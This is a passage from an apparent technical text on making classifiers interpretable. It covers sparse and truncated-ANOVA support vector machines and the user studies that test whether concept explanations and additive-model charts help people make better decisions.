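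If $w$ has five nonzero entries but each summary combines 20,000 genes, the model still uses up to 20,000 genes. Krell's backtransformation expresses the complete procedure in terms of the original data, so an expert can notice, for example, that it relies on a measurement artefact. To keep the list of genes short, the designer has to limit the number of genes directly.

The reader also has to understand what the features mean. Most doctors would learn little from a list of 30 gene names. Even when the features are familiar, only tests with users can establish whether a short list improves their decisions.

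## Making a nonlinear support vector machine readable

A short list of weights cannot separate the classes in every problem. If a disease is common among people with very low or very high levels of a hormone, no single weight on the hormone separates patients from healthy people. A support vector machine can handle such cases with a kernel, but it then usually lacks the weights that make the linear version readable.

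### Why a kernel leaves no weight per feature

The similarity that a kernel $K$ computes equals an inner product after some function $\Phi$ has transformed both inputs:

$$K(x,z) = \Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(z)$$

The machine is still linear, but in the transformed features. With two features, for example, the kernel $(x\cdot z)^2$ corresponds to $\Phi(x) = (x_1^2,\ \sqrt2\,x_1x_2,\ x_2^2)$, so a reader could still list three weights. The popular Gaussian kernel has infinitely many transformed features, and training never computes them:

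$$K(x,z) = \exp\Big(-\sum_j \frac{(x_j-z_j)^2}{2\ell^2}\Big)$$

The length $\ell$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The exponential of a sum is a product, so each feature contributes a factor to the similarity. A feature's effect therefore depends on all the others, and no single number or curve can describe it. For a support vector at (0, 0) and $\ell = 1$, raising the first feature from 0 to 1 lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.61 if the second feature is 0, but only from 0.14 to 0.08 if the second feature is 2.

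### Few support vectors or few features

Researchers use the name "sparse support vector machine" for two kinds of model. One has few support vectors, so each prediction needs fewer similarity calculations, and a person might inspect those training points as examples. The other uses few features or feature groups, which makes the decision function easier to read.

One way to get few support vectors is to put an l0 penalty on the weights $\alpha_i$ of the training points:

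$$\min_{\alpha\ge0}\ \tfrac12\Big\lVert\sum_i\alpha_iy_ix_i\Big\rVert^2-\sum_i\alpha_i+\mu\lVert\alpha\rVert_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\alpha_iy_i=0$$

Designers then compute the feature weights with the usual formula, $w=\sum_i\alpha_iy_ix_i$, which comes from the theory of convex problems. The l0 penalty makes the problem nonconvex, so it was unclear whether the resulting classifier was optimal in any sense. Zhang, Xiu and Qi (2026), in *Local Duality for Sparse Support Vector Machines*, prove for linear machines that every local optimum of the penalised problem gives a local optimum of

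$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+\lambda\cdot\#\{i: y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)<1\}$$

This second problem balances a wide margin against the number of training points that fall short of it, whereas the standard machine uses the total amount by which they fall short. Neither formula limits the number of features.

At these optima, the support vectors all lie exactly on the margin, so a person inspecting them sees borderline cases rather than typical members of each class. Misclassified points, which a reviewer might most want to see, get a weight of zero.

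The choice of support vectors can also be arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues give an example with the points (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) in class +1 and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in class −1. This problem has five local optima with support vectors. One relies on (0, 0) and (0, 1) and has the weights (0, −2), so it uses only the second feature. Another relies on (0, 0) and (1, 0) and uses only the first. A third relies on (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) and has the weights (−2, 2). A designer could count how often each point appears across the optima, but finding every optimum is impractical for large datasets.

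In tests on eight real datasets, solving the counting problem usually left fewer points short of the margin than standard machines did. However, standard machines with some settings misclassified fewer points on two of the datasets, and the paper describes no test on held-out data. *Minimal Support Vector Machine* (Zheng and Ding, 2018), an earlier proposal, penalises the square root of each point's slack. On one of seven small image tasks, it cut the average number of support vectors from 38.2 to 22.4 and raised accuracy from 67% to 72%. With so few images, this is weak evidence of better accuracy. The method also does not remove features.

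### Adding up small kernels

To make the decision function readable, the designer can replace the product over features with a sum. An additive kernel gives each feature $j$ its own kernel $k_j$. Substituting the sum into the classifier and changing the order of summation gives

$$f(x)=b+\sum_i\alpha_iy_i\sum_jk_j(x_{ij},x_j)=b+\sum_j\underbrace{\sum_i\alpha_iy_i\,k_j(x_{ij},x_j)}_{f_j(x_j)}$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve that depends on one feature. In the earlier example, raising the first feature from 0 to 1 now lowers the similarity by 0.39, whatever the second feature's value. The classifier may have thousands of support vectors, but the reader sees only one curve per feature.

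For interactions, the ANOVA kernel of order $t$ multiplies the small kernels within every group of $t$ features and adds up the products. For pairs, this is

$$K_2(x,z)=\sum_{j<l}k_j(x_j,z_j)\,k_l(x_l,z_l)$$

The classifier then splits into one surface per pair. These surfaces still need purification, because a pair's kernel can also express main effects. At the highest order, the only group contains every feature. *Fast Evaluation of Additive Kernels* (Wagner, Nestler and Stoll, 2024) shows that this term is the ordinary Gaussian kernel when its Gaussian parts have equal length scales. The order therefore determines whether the model is a set of curves or as opaque as an ordinary Gaussian support vector machine.

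With 20 features, there are 20 main effects, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. All orders together give more than a million terms. The number is less of a problem for a computer than for a reader, as Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen (2011), in *Additive Gaussian Processes*, demonstrate. Their method computes the sum over all groups of a given size without listing them. For three features whose kernels have the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the sum over pairs is

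$$\tfrac12\big[(0.9+0.5+0.2)^2-(0.9^2+0.5^2+0.2^2)\big]=0.73$$

which equals 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10. This makes training feasible, but a person would still have 190 surfaces to look at. The designer therefore has to limit the order and also select among the groups that remain.

Wagner and colleagues select the groups before training and add up one Gaussian kernel per group. Splitting 20 features into six groups of three and one of two leaves only seven kernels. The simplest grouping follows the order of the columns, but it can separate the hour from the type of day, and the model then cannot represent their interaction.

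### The truncated-ANOVA classifier

Akhalaya, Nestler and Potts (2024), in *Fast and Interpretable Support Vector Classification Based on the Truncated ANOVA Decomposition*, instead start with all small groups and let a first round of training show which to keep. They transferred the approach from earlier work on regression. It has five steps:

1. The designer sets the largest group size, usually two, and rescales every feature. If the features run from 0 to 1, the program describes each one by a few cosine waves, $\sqrt2\cos(\pi kx)$ for $k=1,2,3$, and each pair by the nine products of their waves.
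2. The designer chooses a penalty on the coefficients $c$ of these waves, either l1 or the sum of their squares (l2).
3. The program finds the coefficients by minimising the penalty plus the average squared slack:

$$\min_c\ \lambda R(c)+\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\max\big(0,\,1-y_if(x_i)\big)^2$$

4. It ranks the groups by their share of the classifier's variance and drops those below a threshold such as 1%.
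5. It trains again using only the remaining groups.

With 20 features, the first step produces 1,771 coefficients, including the constant. Adding triples would bring the total to 32,551, and allowing groups of any size would require about a trillion. The designer can also replace the cosines with step-shaped wavelets, which suit sudden jumps but need many more coefficients.

The third step solves the primal problem by finding the coefficients directly instead of a weight for every training point. The usual kernel method needs a table of similarities between all pairs of points, which has 100 million entries for 10,000 points. For the l1 penalty, the program alternates between a step that reduces the error and one that moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.1, a coefficient of 0.35 becomes 0.25 and one of −0.06 becomes 0.

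The ranking in the fourth step is simple because the waves are orthogonal. The variance share of a group $u$ is

$$\rho(u)=\frac{\sum_{k\in u}c_k^2}{\sum_{k\ne0}c_k^2}$$

where the upper sum covers the waves that belong to the group and the lower one covers all waves except the constant. Suppose the coefficients are 0.6 and 0.2 for the hour, 0.3 for the temperature and 0.1 for the pair. Their squares add up to 0.5, so the shares are 80%, 18% and 2%. A threshold of 5% would remove the pair.

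### What the classifier found

Akhalaya and colleagues first tested whether the ranking recovers a known structure. They used the Friedman formula from the tree experiments and had the classifier predict whether the formula's output was above its mean. With 1,000 training points and a threshold of 1%, the method kept exactly the five main effects and the one interaction in the formula. Both penalties found the right groups, though l1 separated relevant from irrelevant groups more clearly in another simulation. The conditions were favourable because the features were independent and the labels had no noise.

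They then used two sets of simulated particle collisions, SUSY with 18 features and HIGGS with 28. The task is to distinguish collisions that produce a particular kind of particle from background events. They trained on 10,000 SUSY events and 50,000 HIGGS events, with an l1 penalty and groups of at most two features.

| Model | Coefficients | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUSY, all groups | 1,432 | 79.7% | 0.855 |
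| SUSY, groups above 1% | 118 | 76.5% | 0.844 |
| SUSY, groups above 2% | 64 | 77.1% | 0.841 |
| HIGGS, all groups | 9,535 | 68.0% | 0.738 |
| HIGGS, groups above 1% | 551 | 68.1% | 0.737 |

On HIGGS, removing most of the coefficients barely reduced performance. On SUSY, accuracy fell by about 3 points, but the smallest model has only seven surfaces, few enough for a person to examine. The AUC fell much less than the accuracy, so part of the loss may come from the refitted model's classification threshold rather than from how it ranks the events.

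There is little evidence on how this compares with standard kernels. Akhalaya and colleagues compare their results with figures from other papers instead of training a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel on the same data. They describe their accuracy on SUSY and HIGGS as similar to earlier methods with additive kernels. On HIGGS, a deep network and a sparse interaction network reached a higher AUC. On 683 breast cancer cases with nine features, they report results as good as those of several methods, including a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel. On 768 diabetes cases, accuracy was not high but was comparable to published results. For each run in these comparisons, they chose the penalty strength that did best on the test data, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

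### When a needed group is missing

The ranking cannot reveal an interaction that the designer excluded before training. Suppose three yes-or-no features determine the class $y$, which is +1 if an odd number of them are "yes" and −1 otherwise. No sum of main effects and pairwise interactions can classify all eight combinations correctly. If $f$ is such a sum, $y\,f(x)$ adds up to zero over the eight combinations, but a perfect classifier would need every product to be positive. More data would not help, and the charts of the remaining terms would not show that an interaction was missing.

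One can detect this by training an unrestricted model on the same data and comparing the two models' errors on held-out cases. Duvenaud and colleagues made this comparison with Gaussian processes, which also predict from kernel similarities. The table gives their mean squared errors on five regression datasets.

| Dataset | Main effects only | Orders up to ten | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
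| bach | 1.259 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| concrete | 0.149 | 0.089 | 0.157 |
| pumadyn-8nh | 0.598 | 0.316 | 0.317 |
| servo | 0.281 | 0.110 | 0.126 |
| housing | 0.161 | 0.102 | 0.092 |

On bach, main effects alone did worse than even linear regression, which had an error of 1.031. On concrete, they did slightly better than the Gaussian kernel, so restricting the model can also help. The comparison does not include a model limited to pairs, which might have closed much of the gap on some datasets.

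Duvenaud and colleagues also estimated how much variance each order contributes, but these shares are a poor guide to which orders to keep. On diabetes data from the Pima population, groups of six features accounted for an estimated 96.4% of the variance, yet the model with main effects alone misclassified 22.4% of cases, compared with 23.1% for the model with all orders. The designer should therefore use held-out error to choose the order.

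### Rankings that change with the data

Akhalaya and colleagues note that their ranking for SUSY depends on the chosen training points and the penalty strength. One reason to expect this is that the model could express similar information through different pairs of features. Physicists calculated ten of the 18 features from the other eight, and five of the seven pairs in the smallest model contain at least one calculated feature.

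Correlation also distorts the variance shares, because the formula treats every combination of feature values as equally common. Suppose two features are identical and each has a coefficient of 0.5 on the same wave, while an independent third feature has a coefficient of 0.8. The two copies act like one feature with a coefficient of 1, so together they matter more than the third, but the formula gives each copy 22% and the third feature 56%. If the copies had coefficients of +1 and −1 instead, they would always cancel out, yet the formula would give each 38%. Depending on its level, a threshold on these shares can therefore remove an important feature that has a near-copy or keep a group of features that has no effect.

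The resampling test for selected features also works for groups if the designer repeats the ranking and refitting on each half of the data and for several penalty strengths. As with single features, the designer can check a group's importance without the variance formula by removing the group and retraining. If two groups replace each other from sample to sample, the designer should also remove both together.

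Wagner and colleagues attribute unstable feature selection mainly to having few samples in many dimensions and seeking the smallest possible set of features. They describe methods that first cluster correlated features, because the clusters vary less between samples, and then select among the clusters. For the SUSY data, that would mean reporting that a cluster of related measurements matters instead of naming one pair from it.

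## Testing whether people decide better with the model

A model can pass every test described so far and still not help the person who uses it. A doctor may ignore a list of concepts, misread a curve, or accept a wrong diagnosis because the reasons next to it look sensible. To find out whether the model helps, a designer has to let people decide cases with and without it and compare their answers with the correct ones.

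### What to compare

A useful test assigns people at random to four groups:

1. The first group gets no help.
2. The second sees only the model's prediction.
3. The third sees the prediction and the reasons for it, such as the concepts the model detected.
4. The fourth can also change the reasons and watch the prediction respond.

Without the second group, a designer could credit the concepts with an improvement that an opaque model of the same accuracy would also have produced. Comparing the third and fourth groups isolates the effect of interventions.

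The test must also include cases that the model gets wrong. If the model is right on a share $q$ of the cases, a person's accuracy is

$$q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

where $a$ is the person's accuracy on cases the model gets right and $b$ is their accuracy on cases it gets wrong. Suppose $q$ is 80%. Someone who always follows the model has an $a$ of 100% and a $b$ of 0%, and so scores 80%. Someone with an $a$ of 85% and a $b$ of 60% also scores 80%, but catches most of the model's errors. A designer therefore needs to report $a$ and $b$ separately.

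### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran this four-group comparison twice. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Everyone judged ten items without feedback, and the model was right on eight of them.

The bottleneck model used six concepts for each task, three pointing to each class. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the bird concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat". Participants in the fourth group could click on a concept to switch it on or off, which updated the prediction. The table shows how often participants chose the right class.

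| Task | No help | Prediction only | Prediction and concepts | Concepts they could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Birds | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

With emails, people did significantly better with any of the three kinds of help than with none, but the three did not differ significantly from one another. With birds, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group without help, but not significantly better than the group that saw only predictions. The prediction-only group did not do significantly better than the group without help. Always following the model would have given 80% accuracy, and the people who saw concepts were only 2 or 3 percentage points above that.

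Even this small advantage may not come from the model's concept scores. Before the task, the two concept groups, but not the other two, read a list of features that explained, for example, that a striped chest points to a Savannah sparrow. Participants could have used the list as a field guide and ignored what the model detected. A fairer test would give the list to everyone, including the group without the model.

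Two of the bird concepts also had misleading names. The "crested head" detector was trained on labels for a brown crown, and the "warm-coloured eyebrow" detector on labels for the colour of the nape, the back of the neck. A participant who looked for a crest was therefore checking a different property from the one the detector was trained on.

### When the model was wrong

On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the prediction. This is the study's best evidence that showing people reasons can help them resist a model's errors. But the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), and people who could change the concepts did not do significantly better than the prediction-only group.

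The value of such a gain depends on how often the model is wrong. The email model was right on 92.3% of its full test set, but the researchers chose items so that it was wrong on 20% of them. At the original error rate of about 8%, a 13-point gain on the items the model gets wrong would add only one point to overall accuracy.

With birds, the concepts seem to have helped people mainly to accept correct predictions. When the model was right, people were right 74% of the time without help, 85% with the prediction alone, 90% with fixed concepts and 89% with concepts they could change. When the model was wrong, people who could change the concepts were right 60% of the time. The overall averages imply roughly 69% for people without help, 55% for those shown only the prediction and 50% for those with fixed concepts, though rounding could shift these estimates by a few points.

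None of these differences on the model's errors was significant, but they don't suggest that fixed concepts protected people from wrong predictions. They rest on only four misclassified photographs, so one unusual bird could change them considerably.

### People who never changed a concept

About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did so (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with birds). As a group, participants were more likely to change concepts that the model had detected wrongly than those it had right. They changed 22% of the wrong ones and 9% of the right ones with emails, and 33% and 5% with birds.

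On emails, participants' accuracy was 82% when they changed a concept and 83% when they did not, which was not a significant difference. On birds, it was 88% when they changed a concept and 79% when they did not. When Bogani and colleagues excluded the people who never changed a concept, the fourth group's accuracy on birds rose from 83% to 86%, significantly better than the prediction-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). With the same exclusion, the two groups' accuracy on emails did not differ significantly.

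People who choose to interact may be more motivated. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but doubt that it explains the whole result, because the exclusion brought no comparable improvement on emails. This doesn't settle the matter, since motivation may help more with birds, where a careful look can show whether a throat is white. It is harder to decide whether an email has an "operational tone". When two of the researchers labelled the concepts, they initially agreed on 74% of the email labels and 90% of the bird labels.

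Random assignment makes only the complete groups comparable, and their results, 83% and 79%, did not differ significantly. The 86% is a good reason to test a display that asks everyone to check at least one concept, but it does not show that offering interventions improves decisions.

An exploratory analysis of the bird study points to another possible benefit of letting people change the concepts. When the model predicted the right species but displayed wrong concepts, people who could not change the concepts became less likely to follow the prediction with each additional wrong concept. People who could change them showed no such decline. The two trends differed significantly (p = 0.042), though neither differed clearly from zero by itself.

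Trust ratings would have been a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. In both studies, the people who intervened rated the model lower than the prediction-only group did on one of eight questions (whether it could outperform a novice), but their decisions were at least as accurate as that group's.

### Corrections by doctors and Blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnose ten skin images with a model that used 22 concepts. The model was right on seven of the ten. The seven participants who intervened by changing concepts were 78.6% accurate, compared with 78.0% for the five who did not. All twelve saw the concepts, so the study cannot show whether seeing them helped.

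When the doctors changed a concept, they agreed with the model's original prediction 65.6% of the time, compared with 81.8% when they left the concepts alone. Furby and colleagues infer that changing concepts helped the doctors match their trust to the model's accuracy of 70%. But the doctors may have changed concepts because they already disagreed with the prediction. Matching the agreement rate to the model's accuracy also doesn't ensure that doctors accept the correct predictions. If the model is right in seven of ten cases, a doctor who accepts four of the correct predictions and all three wrong ones agrees with it 70% of the time but gets only 40% of the diagnoses right.

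In a second study, 104 people in eight groups of 13 played Blackjack with recommendations from one of two models. A move counted as right if it matched a strategy guide. One model was right on 98.9% of its test examples and the other on 81.3%. Players who also saw concepts, such as the total value of their cards, chose better moves than players who saw only the recommendation. They were right 91.0% of the time instead of 84.6% with the more accurate model, and 81.4% instead of 78.1% with the other (p = 0.042 for both models together). Letting players change the concepts did not significantly improve their choices further. Even the best group was right less often than the more accurate model was on its test examples, so its players would probably have done better by always following the recommendation.

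These results also qualify those of the simulated interventions in earlier sections, where a program filled in the true concept values and the model's error usually fell. The doctors, and the players with the weaker Blackjack model, also mostly made the concept values more accurate. The weaker Blackjack model's recommendations improved, but the doctors' changes tended to make the skin model's predictions slightly worse.

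One reason is that people also use interventions to explore. Furby and colleagues classified about half of the doctors' changes and two thirds of the players' changes as adjustments rather than error corrections, for example when a participant moved the same slider several times. Bogani and colleagues say that sliders are confusing for yes-or-no concepts, and used on-off switches in their own studies. A test should also let people reset their experiments and confirm the values they believe, so the designer can measure corrections separately from exploration.

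### How many concepts people can check

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested explanations of different lengths with 125 online participants. People recognised 71.7% of the relevant concepts in an image when the explanation contained 8 concepts, and 56.8% when it contained 32. Most participants wanted explanations with no more than 32 concepts.

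People will tolerate up to that number of concepts, but a display that long isn't safe, because people shown 32 concepts missed more than four in ten of them.

Short explanations did not guarantee understanding either. Participants given explanations with 8 concepts predicted the model's output correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for explanations made of example images. Results varied widely between people, so the difference is little evidence that concepts work better. Predicting a model's output is also a different skill from noticing its errors.

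### Reading short linear models and curves

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) varied the number of features in a linear model and whether participants could see inside it. The study separately measured whether participants could work out the model's predictions themselves, how far they departed from its advice, and whether they noticed its mistakes.

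*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) summarizes a study in which people found it easier to reproduce the predictions of models with few features. Neither the number of features nor the model's transparency affected their willingness to follow a prediction. Too much transparency could make people follow the model when it was wrong, because it overloaded them with information. Users may therefore be able to calculate the predictions of a support vector machine with eight weights by hand, yet be no better at catching its errors.

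Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists read additive models. They trained a model made of main-effect curves to predict who earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and deliberately introduced errors into the data. For instance, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the dataset, which produced a spike at 38 in the model's curve for age. Some participants saw the additive model, and others saw SHAP explanations of an opaque tree ensemble.

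Of the 11 data scientists the researchers observed in person, only four questioned the spike. One of the other seven, looking at the additive model's own curve, said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Three noticed that education appeared twice under different names, and one noticed that one type of employer appeared under three names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six planted issues, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

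In a survey of 197 data scientists, those who used additive models answered more questions about the charts correctly than those who used SHAP, and reported less mental effort. In half of the surveys, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. This lowered confidence in the model, more so among users of the additive model than among users of SHAP.

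However, it did not significantly change how ready people thought the model was for deployment. Only 18.3% of all respondents gave the model a low rating for readiness. Across both tools, only 1.9% accurately explained the score axis of the charts for single features, and another 7.5% explained it in part. The additive model was easier to read than the post-hoc explanation, but most readers still could not say what its numbers meant. Heat maps of interactions would probably be harder to understand.

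Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) built Gamut, an interactive viewer for additive models. The data scientists who tried it had different reasons for interpreting a model and often had to balance simplicity against completeness. They asked to use Gamut in their own work, which is evidence that they want such a tool but not that they make better decisions with it.

### Planning a test

Six to eight concepts is a reasonable number for a first display. A designer who needs more can add a group of participants who see a longer list and measure the effect of the extra length. These studies don't establish a comparable limit for curves or heat maps. If a credit model still has 15 curves and 24 heat maps after pruning, the display could show the six largest contributions for each applicant and the sum of all the others. If that sum often decides the outcome, six contributions are too few to explain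 the decision.

Before the test, participants should answer a few questions with known answers, such as how much the score changes when age rises from 30 to 40. If most of them fail, the designer should first improve the labels and instructions, because otherwise the main test would measure the effect of a chart that most of them misunderstand. The participants should also resemble the eventual users, because results from people who have never seen a Savannah sparrow do not carry over to ornithologists.

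The cases should cover different kinds of failure. In some, the model should predict the wrong class because it misdetects a concept. In others, the prediction should be wrong even though the concepts are right, so the user has no concept to correct. In a third kind, the prediction should be right even though the concepts are wrong. For an additive model, the designer can plant a fault such as the spike at 38 and see which users report it.

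A study needs enough model errors to measure how people respond to them, but not so many that people stop trusting the model. Bogani and colleagues kept the bird model's error rate close to its real one, so each person saw two errors and each group of 86 people gave 172 answers on them. If about 60% of such answers are right, chance can easily produce a gap of up to 10 percentage points between two groups, so smaller effects on these answers may go unnoticed. Using more people and more distinct misclassified cases is better than repeating the same four photographs.

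The main measures are people's accuracy on the cases the model gets right and on those it gets wrong. With the formula above, the designer can use these to estimate overall accuracy at the error rate expected in use, assuming that people would behave the same way at that rate. Time per case also matters, since a display that adds one point of accuracy but doubles the time may not be worth using. Confidence and trust ratings can help explain a result, but the designer should not use them to judge whether people decide better with the model.

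The designer should write down in advance which results would count against the model. Kaur and colleagues registered their survey's outcomes and comparisons before analysing the data, which prevents a researcher from picking the most flattering comparison afterwards.

| Result | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| People with reasons are no more accurate than people with the prediction alone | Showing the reasons |
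| Reasons raise accuracy where the model is right and lower it where the model is wrong | Relying on the reasons to catch errors |
| A printed list of the features helps as much as the model's concept scores | Using the model to detect the concepts |
| People who can change the reasons do no better than people who cannot | The controls for changing them |
| People with the model do worse than the model alone | Leaving the final decision to a person, if accuracy is the only aim |

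A finding of "no better" depends on how large an improvement the designer requires. For example, the designer might decide that the reasons are worth showing only if they add at least 3 points of accuracy. If the 95% confidence interval for their effect runs from −1 to +2 points, the result counts against showing them. If it runs from −4 to +8, the test was too small to decide. The calculation should include everyone in the group, even those who never touched the controls, because some eventual users won't touch them either.
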